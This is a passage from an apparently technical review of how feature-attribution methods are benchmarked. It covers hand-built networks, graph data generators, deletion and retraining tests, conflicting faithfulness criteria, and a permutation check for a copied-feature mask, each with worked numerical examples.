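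BAM also compares a single network's responses to different inputs. Removing the pasted object made the scene network more confident on most images, so Yang and Kim conclude that the object matters less than the scenery it covers. But an object that lowers the network's confidence still affects the output, so an attribution map that ignores signs can be faithful when it gives that object a high score.

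### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights themselves in AttributionLab, after finding that a trained network did not use half of its mask. In the main task, the network must identify the colour that fills the most pixels among several patches on a plain background. It consists of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For a whole number x, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 1 if x is 5 or more and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the matching expression for 6, ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6), leaves 1 only when x is exactly 5. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, add up to 3 only when the pixel has the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and convert the counts into probabilities.

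Every pixel of a target colour therefore adds the same amount to that colour's count, and no other pixel adds anything. Pixels of competing colours lower the probability, so the ground-truth attributions have signs as well. Training cannot change these contributions. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it comparable in size to a small trained network.

The network is still unusual because it stops counting a pixel if the pixel's red value changes by one unit out of 255. Few trained networks respond so abruptly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully resemble a trained network. In their view, a method that fails on it can't be faithful for every network of that type, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained one.

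Knowing the weights exactly doesn't determine the right baseline either. Integrated Gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test when its path started from the true background colour and failed when it started from black. The test's answer key assumes that a missing patch looks like the background, but with a black baseline, the background itself counts as a change. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the model that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, including black, so some credit for the background could be correct in that version.

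*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller hand-built networks like unit tests, the short checks programmers use to test one behaviour at a time. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. The tests exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library for attribution. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where most other methods had none. Following the original DeepLIFT paper's instructions reduced the error to zero. It would have been much harder to rule out the network as the cause if it had been trained rather than built by hand.

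When features interact, a benchmark's designer still has to choose how the answer key divides credit among them. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Setting x to zero lowers it by 6 and setting c to zero lowers it by 4, so the separate effects add up to more than the output. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give 4 to x and 2 to c. On a network of this kind, Integrated Gradients and the product of input and gradient both had zero error, which implies that the key gives x all 6 and c nothing, even though the output depends on c. Sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073, at least part of which comes from dividing credit differently than the key does, not from a mistake about the network.

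Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on trained networks and generally found larger errors, which they expected because a trained network may not match the key. Integrated Gradients was an exception on the cancelling features, with an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

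### A generator for graphs

GraphXAI, the software library that accompanies *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, uses trained networks but is designed to generate data with a single valid explanation. To avoid pitfalls that Faber and colleagues had identified, the paper requires a ground truth with no redundant explanations, no weak predictors and no trivial explanations. The library's data generator, ShapeGGen, joins many small graphs that each contain a motif, such as a house, and labels each node by the number of motifs that touch its immediate neighbourhood. With two classes, the network has to distinguish nodes near one motif from nodes near two, so it can't classify them just by detecting a house.

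These conditions are sensible, but the generator does not ensure that a network meets them. It also derives some of each node's features from the label, four out of eleven in the main dataset. A network could use these features, the houses or both, but the key marks both. The paper also defines the mask to cover motifs anywhere within the network's reach, which is three steps in the main dataset, although only motifs that touch the immediate neighbourhood affect the label.

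When a dataset has several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares an attribution with each and keeps the best match. In the copied-feature example, the valid explanations would be x1 alone and x2 alone. For the model that returns x2, an attribution to x2 would correctly get a perfect score, but so would an attribution to x1, which the model doesn't use.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests need no mask. They remove the highest-scoring features first and measure how quickly the output falls. Insertion tests start from an empty input and restore the features in the same order. Both use the model being explained, so it doesn't matter which features generated the labels.

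The result depends on what replaces a removed feature. Take the model that returns x2 and an input where x1 and x2 are both 1. Replacing x2 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, and replacing x1 changes nothing, so the correct attribution scores well. XAI-Bench's faithfulness measure instead removes features conditionally. The replacement for x2 is then inferred from x1 and is still 1, so the output doesn't change and the correct attribution appears worthless. Replacement with 0 also fails for an input where both features are already 0. *GInX-Eval* reports a similar sensitivity in graphs. It ranked attribution methods once by deleting edges and once by setting their weights to zero, and the top three differed on five of six datasets.

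Removing features one at a time can also hide joint effects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 if either of two features is 1. When both are 1, removing either one first leaves the output unchanged, so that feature appears useless in the test.

AttributionLab can measure the error in such tests because its hand-set weights provide a correct ranking of the attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues compared this ranking with those from deletion and insertion tests, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the network that ignores unfamiliar colours, the correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. For the network that responds to them erratically, it was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Off-distribution inputs therefore make the tests considerably less reliable, but insertion ranked the methods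 poorly even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to deal with off-distribution inputs. The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the highest-scoring features from every example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a good attribution.

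The following table applies this to the model that returns x2, with labels that are 0 or 1 equally often.

| Features replaced with 0 | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100% | 100% |
| x2 | 50% | 100% |
| x3 (noise) | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% |

After x2 is removed, the retrained model uses x1 instead and is as accurate as before, so ROAR rates the only feature the original model uses as no more important than noise. When two features are removed, a wrong attribution can score better than the correct one. An attribution that divides the credit equally between x1 and x2 lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, while the correct attribution, in which the other four features tie at zero, does so only if the tie happens to break in favour of x1. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection, that retraining measures how much information about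 the label is left in the data, and a model need not have used all of it.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), investigated why ROAR rates many respected attribution methods no better than random. They attribute this partly to redundancy but more to what they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, which leaves in features with negative scores that can be very informative. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" equal raw scores, and fur then adds 1 to the score for cat and 2 to the score for dog. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so fur gets a negative attribution for "cat" even though it raised that class's raw score. A retrained network can still use the fur to tell cats from aeroplanes.

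In Cai and colleagues' small-scale tests, all three gradient-based methods did worse than random removal under ROAR when 90 per cent of the features were removed. They then reversed the procedure, keeping the top 10 per cent and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining was better. Integrated Gradients now came first on all three image datasets. They regard this as a sign that the new test works, because Integrated Gradients has a theoretical advantage in its explicit baseline. The argument is partly circular, because the test fills in removed pixels with the same baseline values and so uses the method's own definition of a missing feature.

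Keeping features solves half of the problem with copies. If only x2 remains, a retrained model reaches 100 per cent, so the test no longer rejects the correct attribution. But the model also reaches 100 per cent if only x1 remains, so the test accepts the wrong attribution too. KAFT-C, a variant that needs less compute, freezes the network's hidden layers and retrains only the final layer. If the hidden layers have discarded x1, keeping x1 alone gives 50 per cent and the test identifies the right feature. If they pass both features on and only the final layer ignores x1, retraining that layer makes the model use x1 again. KAFT-C stays much closer to the original model than ROAR does, but it measures which features the hidden layers carry, not which features the output depends on.

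### Criteria that disagree about a known function

Criteria can disagree even when the function is known exactly and nobody retrains it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight criteria in a common form and constructed a small case in which three of them conflict. A function of four on–off features returns 20 when all are on. Switching off the first feature alone lowers the output by 12, and switching off the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The three criteria are:

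- Infidelity: the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in output when that feature alone is off. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency: the fall in output when only the two highest-scoring features stay on. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: the fall in output when those two features are off. Higher is better.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
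|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution highest. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each is valid because it tests a different claim: that the scores predict the effect of single changes, that the chosen features are enough to support the output, or that the output depends on them. Calling an attribution "faithful" does not specify which claim it makes, so that has to depend on how the attribution is used.

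They illustrate this with the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each half of the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

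### Correcting the mask for the copied feature

The copied-feature benchmark only needs to establish that the output depends on a feature, and a short check can do this before any scoring. The check adapts SMERF's one-object changes to tabular data. An evaluator permutes the values of x1 across the examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the trained model again without retraining it. The evaluator then restores x1 and does the same with x2. The table shows four examples, with a permutation that swaps the values of the second and third.

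| Example | x1 | x2 | Output | Output with x1 permuted | Output with x2 permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permuting x1 or any of the noise features x3 to x5 never changes the output, while permuting x2 changes it in two of the four examples and in about half of a large dataset. The mask should therefore contain x2 instead of x1. This correction raises the AUROC of the faithful attribution from 0.375 to 1.

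If another training run had produced a model that averages the two copies, both permutations would have changed the output and both features would belong in the mask. The check also works for a model that returns 1 when either copy is 1, because permuting either feature changes about a quarter of the outputs. Comparing outputs is better than comparing accuracy, since a feature can shift a predicted probability without changing the predicted class.

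Like interventional removal, the permutations create inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, so the result shows how a trained network behaves when the copies differ. The corrected mask applies to the whole dataset, so a feature that the model uses for only some inputs would need a separate check on those inputs. A benchmark that corrects its mask this way can't fairly rank permutation importance against other methods, because the mask and the method's scores would come from the same calculation.
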